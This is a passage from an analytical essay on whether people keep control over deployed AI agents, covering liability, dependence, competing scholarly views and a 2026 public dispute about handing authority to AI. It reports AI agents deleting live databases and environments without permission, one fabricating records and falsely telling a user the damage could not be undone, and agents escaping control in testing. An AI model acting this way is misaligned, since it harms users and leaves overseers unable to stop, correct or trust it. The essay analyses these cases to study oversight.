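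Blycha and colleagues worry more about the opposite problem, harm for which nobody can identify the responsible person, especially when agents from several organisations work together. Courts settle such questions long after the event. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as the legal responsibility of a named person or company, and having a computer check the agent's actions against legal rules as it acts. The checks could give a company some control over individual acts, as long as somebody had foreseen the situation and written a rule for it. The register would only show who is legally responsible. All hundred tyre agents could be registered and pass every check, and the driver with the flat tyre would still pay the extra $70.

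### Signs that payment is hiding the loss

An investigator who suspects that a company is paying for outcomes nobody controls could start with its accounts. Suppose an energy supplier's billing agent overcharges 3,000 customers a year by an average of $80. The supplier refunds them all and budgets $240,000 for next year's refunds. If none of the refunds led anyone to change the agent, liability has made the supplier pay for the errors without correcting their cause. This may not mean that the supplier has lost control, because supermarkets also budget for broken eggs even though they know how to break fewer. The investigator should therefore ask whether anyone at the supplier knows how to reduce the errors and what it would cost.

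Another sign of lost control is that the people who answer for decisions cannot explain them. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a customer's database during a freeze on changes and created more than 4,000 fake user records. It falsely told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that he could not undo the damage, but he recovered the data by hand. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, conclude that companies need logs that record what an agent does as it does it, because the system that caused the harm may also make up the explanation. A manager who has only the agent's later account of a decision can still answer for it in court, but cannot reliably explain it.

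An off switch may also be useless because the organisation can no longer manage without the AI agent. Suppose 80 clerks at a benefits office once processed 2,000 claims a day, or 25 each. The agent now does the work, and six clerks remain to handle unusual cases. If they switched it off, they could process 150 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,850 daily. Nobody would dare leave the agent off for a week, even if it were making serious mistakes. The office could find out how dependent it has become by working without the agent for one day every few months.

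Some harms are too small for anyone to sue over. If an AI agent overcharges two million phone customers by $3 each, they lose $6 million together, but no one hires a lawyer to recover $3. Regulators and class actions can combine small claims if somebody notices the pattern. Medsker and Virmani point out that Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada because the harm was distinct, the victim was easy to identify, the chain of causes was simple and a suitable tribunal existed. They think these conditions rarely occur together.

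Loss of human control is hardest to detect when the effects break no law. The night-time tyre surcharge may well be legal, and so may trading programs that learn to hold back without an agreement. In such cases there is no claim, payout or answerable party, so court records would show nothing wrong. An investigator would have to look at the outcomes and ask the people involved whether any of them wanted this. In the tyre region, the drivers and most of the owners would say no.

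### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and institutions to stay in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without taking it over. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but argue that capability leads to a loss of control only if it also gives AI systems power, which they think people can prevent.

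Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories similarly needed nearly forty years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also think an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

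Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving everything it does. They concede that when a person must approve every action, the person usually ends up as a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful rival. This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition. But Narayanan and Kapoor see many other options, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, narrow permissions and actions that people can reverse. They predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

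They also have a good answer to the problem of the hundred tyre shops. Competition has often pushed companies to neglect safety, as it did with American steamboats, mines and meatpackers. Those companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear the cost. The market sometimes rewards caution too. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

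Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a single company can keep control over deployment and the power to stop the system. The trading pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash are a real example of an automatic cut-out. Narayanan and Kapoor largely give up control over the act itself, which is reasonable if the limits around the system are tight enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker for whole industries, and their own main exception is social media. Many people blame the algorithms that choose what users see for harm to society, but researchers still disagree about whether the algorithms caused it, so no company has had to pay for it. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where people can usually tell which product failed, and others to resemble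 social media. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have been clearer about the need to prepare for these more diffuse risks. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although countries may find it harder than businesses to agree to switch off their AI systems together.

AI has also spread faster in some places than their comparison with electricity suggests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Change is likely to be fastest at an AI company, and engineers can test and undo most code more easily than a surgeon can undo an operation. The figure is therefore weak evidence about hospitals, but it shows that skilled work can pass to AI within a few years. OpenAI's repeated loss of control over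 its agents during testing also casts some doubt on the view that companies will avoid poorly controlled AI because it is bad for business.

Much of the disagreement is about whether governments will keep responding to the public. Steamboat passengers could get a safety law partly because politicians needed their votes and the economy depended on their work. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that regulation will keep working in roughly this way. Kulveit and colleagues think it may stop working when people need it most. If so, laws that limit what AI systems may do are much more valuable now than they would be once governments depended on those systems.

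Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the forecast of gradual disempowerment on sociological grounds. He thinks it includes every process that would make the problem worse and leaves out those that would slow it down, such as people noticing what is happening to them, arguing about what it means and organising against it. He borrows the idea that technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them.

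Jedlička is probably right that a society would not lose human control completely without resisting. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that 57% of Americans in one survey this year opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, with changes that may branch, reverse or come suddenly, but he does not promise that resistance would restore control. People also need something visible to resist. Neighbours can photograph a data centre and vote against it, but a hundred pricing agents that obey the law give them much less to organise around. A company that promptly pays everyone who complains may even placate the people most likely to lead the opposition.

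### Did people choose it all?

Medsker and Virmani argue that what looks like a machine's decision is always the product of goals, limits and permissions that people chose. If an agent deletes a live computer system, people gave it permission to delete things, designed its training and approved its use. They dislike the phrase "autonomous behaviour" as an explanation for accidents because it draws attention away from these people.

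One of Medsker and Virmani's examples is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live environment without asking anyone, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer could not have interrupted the deletion. Amazon had a rule that two people must approve such changes, but had never extended it to AI agents.

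Both accounts trace the outage to human choices and disagree only about who made them. They are good evidence that people at Amazon controlled the deployment, since narrower permissions or a second approval could have prevented the deletion. But, as at PocketOS, nobody controlled the deletion itself or had the power to stop it, because the agent chose to delete and finished before anyone could react.

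Medsker and Virmani would accept much of this. They write that no individual fully controls what such agents do, and that required human review often works as a legal shield for the company rather than a real safeguard. Their claim about human choices is therefore a good reason to hold people answerable and to investigate who set the permissions, but it does not show that those people were in control when the harm happened.

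It is even less helpful for a whole market. Human owners granted every permission in the tyre region, but none of them chose the night-time surcharge. The claim may also become less true as AI systems take over some of the choices. The Straits Times reports that Claude is speeding up the development of Anthropic's next model. People at Anthropic can still authorise that model's training, but if AI does more of the design, they will make fewer of the choices that shape the model's later behaviour.

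### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leading figures at AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand major decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). A week earlier, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had described a meeting with someone at a large AI laboratory who would have preferred a different future but saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI.

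The argument sharpened on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well.

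People who favour handing over some decisions often point to self-driving cars. If the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, anyone who insists on human driving has to explain why keeping control is worth the extra deaths. This argument is powerful when people agree on how to measure success, but it is much harder to apply to a tax system, because people disagree about what a good one would achieve.

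Rivals rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said Axios's report had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), his examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thinks more independence for AI is often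 clearly desirable. He also said that companies may need to slow or stop some automation, for instance when AI could develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for a single task. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up control over each turn but still chooses the destination. The distinction works less well when the effects of many tasks add up. Each tyre agent sets one shop's prices, but together the agents determine what every stranded driver in the region pays. Nobody decided to let AI govern the tyre market. Anyone who wants to maintain Amodei's distinction would therefore have to monitor the combined effect of the tasks and have the authority to change it.

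He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. OpenAI went somewhat beyond a slogan on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would apply to AI as a whole, so it addresses the problem that a rule about single tasks would miss. But if OpenAI held back alone, it could lose to other laboratories.

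Some observers doubt that either company has a workable plan. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most AI companies sincerely dislike the idea but have found nothing better. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

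A country could keep all its liability laws whichever of these people got their way. The insurer would still pay after a crash, and the shop owner would still compensate the buyer of a cracked tyre. A government would learn more about whether people still controlled the tyre market by ordering all hundred shops to switch off their agents for a week. If prices settled and the owners coped, the government would know that people could take back control of the market. It might instead find that the owners no longer knew how to set a price, while there was still time to teach them.
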